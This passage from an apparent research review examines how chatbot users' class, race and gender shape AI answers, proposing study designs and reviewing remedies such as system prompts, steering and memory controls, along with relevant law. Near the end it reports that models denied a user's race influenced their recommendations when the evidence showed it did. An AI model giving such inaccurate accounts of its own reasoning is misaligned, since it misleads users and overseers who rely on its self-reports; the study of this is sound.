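| | Label: "I am a man" | Label: "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 |
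| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point difference came from what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label. The bottom-right figure is the sum of the other two because the equation assumes that a label has the same effect on everyone's prompts.

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the experiment with race. Replacing the label "I am white" with "I am Black" changed the share by only 0.03 points, while prompts written by Black people led to a share 0.66 points higher than prompts written by white people did. The researchers warn that companies may have trained models to be especially careful about explicit statements of race. A model that ignores "I am Black" might still respond to a name or a dialect.

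The label effect is easy to interpret because the labels were assigned at random. The author effect can have more than one cause. Men mentioned stocks more, and women mentioned debt and safe savings products more, so the model may have given people the kind of advice they asked for. It may also have inferred an author's gender from her writing and adjusted its advice. The two-thirds therefore can't all be attributed to differences in what people wanted.

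Class could also explain part of the author effect. The design removes much of its influence by comparing men's and women's prompts at similar incomes and replacing the amounts they mention. But a prompt can still contain other signs of class, such as a payday loan or unfamiliarity with investment terms. In the same study, the average share of savings in equities was about 1.6 points lower when the prompts came from people who made mistakes on a test of financial knowledge than when they came from people who made none. Choukhmane and colleagues did not adjust the gender comparison for financial knowledge, which tends to increase with schooling.

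### Randomizing class labels

To adapt this design to class, a researcher would collect conversations from people who had reported both their race and their class, remove explicit statements of either, and then add random labels for both. A label might combine "I am Black" or "I am white" with "I earn $30,000 a year" or "I earn $150,000 a year". The equation would then have four effects:

answer = β₁ × author's race + β₂ × author's class + β₃ × stated race + β₄ × stated class + e

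The label effects, β₃ and β₄, show how the model's responses change when it is told a user's race or income. The author effects, β₁ and β₂, show how its responses vary with who wrote the conversation. β₁ is the gap in responses to conversations by Black and white people of the same class, and β₂ is the gap between classes within each race. Researchers can't randomly assign people a race or class, so β₁ and β₂ could still include the effects of region or anything else that differs between the authors.

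Class is harder to handle this way than gender. Income sometimes justifies a different answer, so the questions should be ones where it doesn't, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom. It is also hard to tell which parts of a conversation indicate someone's class. A researcher can easily delete "I earn $30,000", but a question about avoiding eviction reveals nearly as much, and deleting every such sign would leave nothing to study.

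Random labels can also contradict the conversation. If a user asks how to avoid eviction and then claims to earn $150,000, the model's answer might reflect the contradiction rather than how it treats high earners. Researchers should therefore check whether the label has a similar effect when it fits the conversation and when it does not. A subtler alternative is to randomize amounts that people already mention, as Choukhmane and colleagues did for a different purpose. For example, a user who complains about a rent increase could be paying $700 a month in one version and $3,500 in another, and both would be plausible.

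### Five other tools

Researchers who can't run such an experiment have other options, and most of these work better in combination:

| Tool | What it needs | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring class in several ways | Survey answers from the people who wrote the conversations | Remove class differences that none of the measures capture |
| Matching on topic | Conversations from every group on the same topics | Include the effect of groups choosing different topics |
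| Crossing class with group | Users who differ only in race and class, in every combination | Reveal how common such users and cues are in real chats |
| Regression with text features | A list of features to measure in each conversation | Separate a cause from something that usually accompanies it |
| Sensitivity analysis | Plausible ranges for how much class differs and how much it matters | Identify the true value within those ranges |

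Using several measures of class helps because their errors differ. In the previous section's example, class accounted for the entire $300 gap between groups A and B, but a measure that was wrong for 20% of people still left gaps of $226 and $176 between people it placed in the same class. Suppose the researcher adds a second measure that is also wrong for 20% of people, with errors unrelated to those of the first, and compares only people whom both measures place in the same class. Among those whom both classify as lower-class, 96% of group A and 87% of group B really are. The remaining gap is about $87 for them and about $60 for those whom both classify as higher-class.

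The comparison achieves this improvement by excluding the 32% of people on whom the two measures disagree. In a real study, this group would include people such as a doctoral student on a small stipend or a plumber who owns a firm, whose conversations might be the most useful for learning whether models respond to money or to schooling. Real measures also tend to share some errors, so the improvement would usually be smaller. A better analysis would keep everyone and report results separately for income, education and occupation.

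Matching on topic can remove part of the effect under study. Suppose that 40% of group A and 20% of group B have been asking about job searches, that this topic lowers a salary recommendation by $900, and that nothing else differs. Members of group A then get recommendations that are $180 lower on average. If the researcher compares only people who discussed the same topic, the gap is zero. This correctly indicates that the model treats the groups the same after similar conversations, but it misses the lower figures that group A gets in practice. If class is the reason more of group A is looking for work, matching also removes the class effect that the researcher hoped to find.

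Matching conversations on topic loses less information when people did not choose their topics. The Community Alignment Dataset contains several conversations that start from the same opening prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* uses these to form sets of four conversations with the same first message, one each by a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Differences within a set can't come from the opening topic but can still come from how people continued, which makes the sets useful for studying framing and style.

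Crossing class with group means giving every race the same range of classes. Priyanshu and colleagues did this by combining wealth with every other attribute of their invented users, and Crabtree and colleagues recommend it for experiments with names. Suppose a model recommends less to Jamal than to Greg when it has no other information about them, but the same to both once they state the same income. The original gap then probably came from inferences about money. If the gap remains, those inferences don't fully explain it. Crabtree and colleagues add that if such inferences are part of how racial discrimination works, adjusting the original gap to remove them would be misguided. In that case, crossing race with class shows how much of the discrimination works through class.

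Regression with text features takes conversations or prompts as they are and estimates which of their features are associated with the model's answers. *Different Demographic Cues* used three predictors: the race signalled by the cue, the race the model inferred and the reading level of the text. It compared answers to the same question, so differences between questions could not affect the result. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.2, each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with a $254 lower salary recommendation. The race the model inferred usually had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal.

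That last result is less informative than it seems, because prompts that differed in the inferred race also tended to differ in the kind of cue. The models recognized Black users far more often from explicit statements than from names or dialect, and hardly ever from conversation histories, so the coefficient may partly reflect other differences between the cues. Reading level has a similar problem, since conversation histories raised it and African American English lowered it. To study class this way, a researcher would need to know the writers' class, then check how much of the gap between classes remains after controlling for topic, reading level and other features. The part that disappears could be due to those features or to something correlated with them.

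When class is missing altogether, sensitivity analysis can at least show how much it would have to matter. A researcher picks plausible values for the difference in class between the groups and for the effect of class on the answer, then subtracts the omitted-variable bias from the observed gap. If group A gets $360 less than group B and is also poorer, these are the gaps that would remain:

| Effect of being lower-class | Lower-class share 10 points higher in A | 20 points higher | 30 points higher |
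|---|---|---|---|
| $500 less | $310 | $260 | $210 |
| $1,000 less | $260 | $160 | $60 |
| $2,000 less | $160 | −$40 | −$240 |

A negative figure means that group A would get more than group B if both had the same class mix. The researcher can't tell from the table alone which cell is right, but outside evidence can rule some out. A survey of chatbot users in the same country could narrow down the columns, and an experiment with realistic signs of class could narrow down the rows. The researcher can also use measured education as a check. If adjusting for education changes the gap by $20, income would need to matter about 18 times as much as education to explain all $360.

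### A design for the missing study

No study has both measured users' class and recorded the answers models give after those users' own conversations. The following design would do both for users in the United States and allow comparisons by race, gender and age.

The researchers would recruit 1,800 adults, 300 for each combination of race (Black or white) and class (three levels), with equal numbers of women and men and a similar spread of ages in each combination. This guarantees comparable people of both races at every level of class. Because the sample's class mix would differ from the population's, the researchers would have to weight the answers by the real class mix of each racial group when estimating the gap that users experience. Recruiting through job centres, employers and libraries as well as survey websites would help reach people who don't take surveys for money.

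Salary recommendations for individuals might vary with a standard deviation of about $1,500, as in the earlier example based on Gemma. The smallest gap that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is then

2.8 × 1,500 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each of the two groups. With 900 people of each race, this is about $200. Within one class, with 300 of each race, it is about $340. Between two classes, with 600 people in each, it is about $240. A much smaller study could easily miss gaps like those in earlier research.

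Each participant would export the ten most recent chats from their own account and remove names and addresses. They would also have a new conversation, with the same chatbot for everyone, on a topic that the researchers assigned at random, such as planning a trip or writing a covering letter. People of different classes may choose different topics in their own chats, but they can't choose the topic of the new conversation, so any class difference there has to come from framing, style or the chatbot's replies.

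The survey would record household income and size, savings and debts, education, occupation, parents' education and self-rated position on the MacArthur ladder. It would also ask about region, first language, device and how often the person uses chatbots. The researchers should choose their main measure of class before they look at any answers, so that they can't pick whichever measure gives the most striking result. Income is a poor measure for comparisons by age, because students and retired people often have low incomes whatever their background. Education or parents' education, compared among people of similar age, would work better.

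The researchers would then place each participant's conversations before 50 questions from the Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark and record the answers of four current models, asking each question three times. With two kinds of conversation, this makes 2.16 million prompts, about a seventh of the number in the study with four cues. They would also ask the questions with no history and with neutral text of the same length. Finally, they would repeat the test on some of the conversations with random labels for race and income added, as described above.

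Studies need to test several models because one model's answers may be a poor guide to another's. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared 24 configurations of 17 models and found that the same patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was significant after correction for the number of tests. They recommend repeating identical prompts to measure how much a model's answers vary when the patient stays the same.

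That variation can look like discrimination if a study compares many groups. Morla and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier draft of their paper, which compared the range across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Even with no discrimination, the range of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. For the three classes in this design, the factor would be 1.5. The researchers should therefore compare the gap between the highest and lowest class with the range of three repeated runs.

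A non-significant gap would not show that models treat the groups alike, so the researchers should also decide in advance how large a gap must be to matter. If they set that limit at $250 and sampled 900 people of each race, the 90% confidence interval would extend about $116 on either side of the estimate. An observed gap of less than about $134 would then support the conclusion that the true gap is below $250.

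These are the main patterns the study could find, and what each would mean:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Black and white users get different answers overall, but not within the same class | Class, or something that goes with it, accounts for the racial gap |
| The gap is about as large within each class as overall | Class, as measured, does not explain the gap, so region, dialect and other differences are the next candidates |
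| There is no gap overall, but there are gaps within classes | The groups' different class mixes were hiding a racial gap |
| Classes get different answers after their own chats, but not after assigned topics | People's choice of topic probably produces most of the class gap |
| Classes still get different answers after assigned topics | Framing, style or the earlier replies contribute to the class gap |
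| Income labels change the answers, but users' own conversations do not differ by class | Models respond to stated income, and experiments with stated income overestimate the effect of ordinary chats |
| All the gaps are reliably below the limit | Class and race make little practical difference to these answers from these models |

Several of these patterns could occur together, and they could differ between salary and medical questions. The racial gap might also be larger in one class than in another. With 300 people per combination, the study could reliably detect a difference in the racial gap between two classes only if that difference were about $485 or more.

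Collecting the conversations would probably be harder than testing the models. People may be unwilling to hand over chats about debts, illnesses or trouble at work, and these chats may reveal the most about class. The researchers should record how many people of each class refuse and how many chats the others withhold. They could also let participants run the test on their own computers and send back only the answers, which would protect privacy but limit the test to models small enough to run there.

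## Ways to reduce unwanted class effects in assistants

The right remedy depends on what causes the gap. Suppose an assistant suggests salaries that are $500 higher on average to upper-class users than to lower-class users with the same job and experience. Guesses about the users' class account for $300 of this. The other $200 comes from topic, because chats about expensive holidays raise the figure for anyone, and upper-class users have more of them. This is how much of the gap would remain if each remedy worked perfectly:

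| Remedy | Remaining gap | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model guessing race and gender | $500 | Little |
| Stop the model guessing class | $200 | Suggestions that fit a budget they never stated |
| Remove all earlier context | $0 | Everything useful in it, such as a qualification they mentioned last week |
| Use earlier context only where it is relevant | $0 | Nothing, if the assistant always judges relevance correctly |

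The hard part is judging which parts of a user's history are relevant. *PersistBench* (2026), which examines when models should set long-term memories aside, describes one kind of failure, in which stored beliefs or attributes sway the answer to a question that calls for a neutral, factual reply. That description covers a guess about the user's class, but it may not cover a chat about hotels that raises a salary figure in a later answer without implying anything about the user, though that effect is just as unwanted.

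Nobody appears to have tested any remedy on the conversations of people who reported their class, so the evidence comes from other groups and from invented users.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the system prompt. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6 27B, using PRISM conversations and the three kinds of question on which groups differed most. The instruction asked the model to reflect on biases that "inferred or stated user characteristics" could introduce, and to give fair advice. The researchers then compared the answers across 11 characteristics, for a total of 22 comparisons for each kind of question.

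| Questions | Significant differences without the prompt | With the prompt | Average gap between the furthest groups without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13 | 1 | 0.73 points | 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 10 | 10 | 2.17 points | 2.47 points |
| Salary | 12 | 12 | $337 | $339 |

The prompt helped only with political questions, where the number of significant differences fell from 13 to 1. Even there, it may have helped less than that drop suggests. The average gap shrank by less than a fifth, so some differences may have fallen just below the threshold for significance.

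The test also required the models to answer yes-or-no questions in a single token, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they could not write out the reflection the prompt called for. A model that reasons before it answers might do better.

But if topic causes much of the gap, the prompt targets the wrong thing. Luxury travel is a topic, not a user characteristic, so a model could follow the instruction and still give a higher salary figure because of an earlier chat about five-star hotels. An instruction to ignore earlier conversations unless they are relevant to the question would target that cause more directly, but the researchers did not test one.

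### Hiding financial details

Priyanshu and colleagues kept information from the agent altogether. In the version of their experiment where agents could look up a user's profile, they blocked one of the five attributes at a time. An agent that asked for the blocked attribute learned only that access was restricted. These are the price gaps between wealthy and poor users for three of the 13 models:

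| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, nothing blocked | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Flights, finances blocked | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| Flights, employment blocked | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| Monthly insurance, nothing blocked | $122 | $284 | $217 |
| Monthly insurance, finances blocked | −$14 | −$9 | −$3 |
| Monthly insurance, employment blocked | $171 | $317 | $246 |

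Across all 13 models, blocking finances left flight gaps of between −$11 and $17. Blocking employment widened the flight gap for 12 of them.

The design almost guaranteed the first result. Unlike real people, the wealthy and poor users came in matched pairs that differed only in their finances. When the agent could not see those finances, only chance could make its recommendations differ within a pair.

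Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that hiding an attribute can widen the gap because several attributes reveal wealth, so the agent relies more on those that remain. In their experiment, though, a user's job did not indicate their finances, since half of the wealthy users had low-paid work. Hiding the job may instead have removed information that conflicted with the user's finances, and so given the finances more influence.

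A calculation shows both effects. Suppose an agent scores each visible attribute 1 if it suggests wealth and 0 if it suggests poverty, then averages the scores. It recommends flights that cost $500 more to a user who averages 1 than to one who averages 0. The last column is calculated assuming that each of the other four attributes suggests wealth for 80% of wealthy users and 20% of poor ones.

| What the agent can see | Gap if attributes are unrelated | Gap if attributes usually agree |
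|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | $100 | $340 |
| Everything except employment | $125 | $350 |
| Everything except finances | $0 | $300 |

When the attributes are unrelated, finances make up a fifth of the average, or a quarter once employment is hidden. When the attributes usually agree, hiding finances removes only $40 of the $340, because the agent can infer much the same thing from the job and the neighbourhood. The drop would be larger for an agent that relied mainly on finances, but hiding a bank balance is unlikely to work as well in a real inbox as it did in the experiment.

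OpenAI already trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs*. That passage does not mention income or occupation, and Claude's memory keeps a user's professional role. Even a filter that deleted both would leave other signs of class in the chat history, such as conversations about overdue rent.

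Deleting every sign of who the user is creates a different problem, because the model then assumes a default user. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 invented requests for universities or neighbourhoods to seven models. When a request contained no sign of race, the recommended universities were between 76% and 84% white on average, depending on the model. White users got much the same suggestions whether or not they revealed their race. Black students who wanted a university with more Black students had to say so, while white students were recommended mostly white universities by default.

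An assistant without context will have a default class too, which may be poor or relatively privileged depending on the model and the task.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Researchers can also edit the model's activations while it answers, without changing the conversation. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues did this with the film recommendations described earlier. They tested race, gender and age, but not class.

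They averaged the differences in activations between conversations with and without cues, which gave them a direction v for each attribute. At a few layers of the model, they then replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here v has length 1, and v · h measures how far the activations point along v. With α = 1, the formula removes the component along v exactly. With α = 5, the strongest setting, it leaves −4 times the original component, so it reverses and enlarges the signal instead of removing it.

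At that setting, the share of Qwen3 8B's recommendations associated with the user's race fell by 13 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues, or about two films across three lists of five. Editing a random direction had almost no effect. The models lost at most 2.8 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

For Qwen, the edit had up to 9.2 times as much effect as a prompt to ignore demographics. This ratio overstates the method's benefit, because it comes from a case where the prompt had almost no effect (0.006 on the study's scale of differences between film lists) and the edit had little (0.055). The edits were also imprecise. Films associated with the target attribute became significantly rarer in seven of the 18 combinations of model, cues and target tested, and the other attribute's films stayed at the same level in only three of those seven.

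A version of the method for class might reduce the effects of topic as well as guesses about class, since the direction would include whatever the cues had in common, such as talk of prices. It could therefore also make a model ignore a budget the user wanted it to follow. Yan and colleagues raise a similar concern about children, who may benefit from age-appropriate films, and do not consider the method ready for products.

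Neplenbroek and colleagues included class in an earlier steering experiment. Some of their invented users stated their class, then mentioned things that stereotypes link to the other class. The researchers steered three models by pushing their activations towards the stated class. Every model then rated that class as more likely in all conversations, compared with 79% to 100% of conversations before steering.

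People rarely state their class, however. For users who had not, the researchers tried to push the activations towards "no information", but this mostly failed. OLMo 2 moved towards "high" whichever class the stereotypes suggested. After low-status stereotypes, the share of conversations in which it rated "low" as more likely fell from 77% to 44%. After high-status stereotypes, the share in which it rated "high" as more likely rose from 85% to 98%.

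### Training on preferred answers

Fang and colleagues tried to train models to ignore irrelevant profiles. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They took 5,000 general questions, attached a random user profile to each and generated five answers. A preferred answer had to be correct, unaffected by the profile and explicit that the profile was irrelevant. Rejected answers were wrong. They filtered the pairs and trained two small models on 500 of them.

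| | Gemma 2 2B before | After | Qwen3 1.7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged users' lead on the emotion test (points) | 5.5 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy on the emotion test with profiles | 53.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| MMLU | 55.7% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.4% |
| Instruction following | 59.5% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 58.8% |

The gap shrank for both models, although Gemma ended up slightly favouring disadvantaged users. Some of the improvement may have little to do with profiles, because the rejected answers were always wrong and so the training also rewarded correctness in general. This could explain why MMLU scores rose by almost seven points.

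The trained models became worse at following instructions, which matters for an assistant that should still remember a user's allergies. Fang and colleagues did not test whether these models still tailored their responses in useful ways, and their profiles do not separate class from other traits.

The same method could reduce the effect of a conversation's topic. A company could put the same salary question after many different real conversations and reward the model for giving the same answer unless something in the conversation is relevant to pay. The company would not have to know any user's class or decide whether the model had inferred it.

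### Memory controls

Users can limit what an assistant remembers, but the controls do not always do what their names suggest. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a detail but does not delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information in the memory summary but leaves past chats in place. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which describes an older version, states that deleting a chat does not erase the memories created from it.

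The same announcement describes temporary chats, which do not use memory. They are probably the most practical option for someone who wants salary advice that isn't influenced by last month's chat about holiday plans. The user has to type in their job, experience and city again, and should ask for the advice before discussing anything else.

The main weakness of this remedy is that people have to suspect a problem before they use it. Few would guess that a chat about hotels could change a salary figure, or a chat about pets could change medical advice. If confident and well-educated users are more likely to find the controls, relying on those controls could even widen a class gap.

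### Telling users what shaped an answer

An assistant could instead tell users when their history has affected an answer. OpenAI's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a feature that lists the past chats, saved memories and other material used to personalize a response. Users can correct or delete what is out of date. OpenAI warns in its *Memory FAQ* that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

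Even a complete list would not show how much each item affected the response. Someone who sees a holiday chat listed under a salary suggestion still doesn't know whether the chat changed the figure by $5 or $5,000.

Asking a model whether a user's identity influenced its answers is not a reliable way to find out. Kantharuban and colleagues followed each set of recommendations by asking whether the user's race had influenced them. When requests only hinted at race, through dialect or an organization the user mentioned, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. Some of the denials were probably accurate, since dialect alone had little effect, but others were wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended neighbourhoods that were 11% Black on average when it had no sign of a user's race, and 18% Black for Black users whose race it denied considering. The study tested 2024 models and did not cover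 class.

A better disclosure would have the assistant answer once with the history and once without it, then tell the user how the answers differ, for example, "I would have suggested $78,000 without your past chats, and $80,000 with them." This would show the effect of topic as well as of any guess about class. It would take about twice as much computing, and the assistant would have to repeat each answer a few times to rule out random variation. A company could reserve it for questions about pay, health, law and benefits.

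### Whether the law protects people by class

Anti-discrimination law in the United States, Britain and the EU gives little direct protection against class discrimination. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but not by class. Some laws protect a narrow aspect of class. For instance, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating against people because their income comes from public assistance.

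Class is not one of the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act 2010. Section 1 of the Act, which is in force in Scotland and Wales, requires public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage in strategic decisions, but individuals cannot sue under it. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on "social origin" and "property", but the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's equality directives, which apply to private companies, do not list class.

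A class-based gap can still be unlawful if it falls mainly on a protected group, which US lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for better jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that it was related to the work. An April 2025 executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies, but workers can still sue under Title VII.

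Under British and EU law, a neutral practice is unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage and the organization cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim (Equality Act, section 19; Race Equality Directive, Article 2).

In an indirect discrimination claim about an assistant, the neutral practice might be letting past chats influence salary suggestions. A claimant would not have to prove that the model had inferred anyone's race. The relevant figure would be the full gap between racial groups, not the smaller gap that remains after adjusting for class. It is less clear who could bring such a claim, because Title VII covers employers and employment agencies, and a chatbot company advising a job seeker is usually neither. British and EU rules on race also cover services to the public, so they are more likely to apply.

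The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to people outside the disadvantaged group. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read easily. The court held that a shopkeeper there could rely on the directive even though she was not Roma. Britain added a similar rule to the Equality Act in 2024. Poorer white users who get the same low salary suggestions as poorer Black users might therefore have a claim too.

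A company that finds a racial gap should be careful about correcting it by race. Adding $300 to every suggestion for one racial group would probably be direct discrimination in Britain and the EU, where the law permits it only in narrow circumstances. Changing how the assistant uses everyone's past chats avoids that problem.
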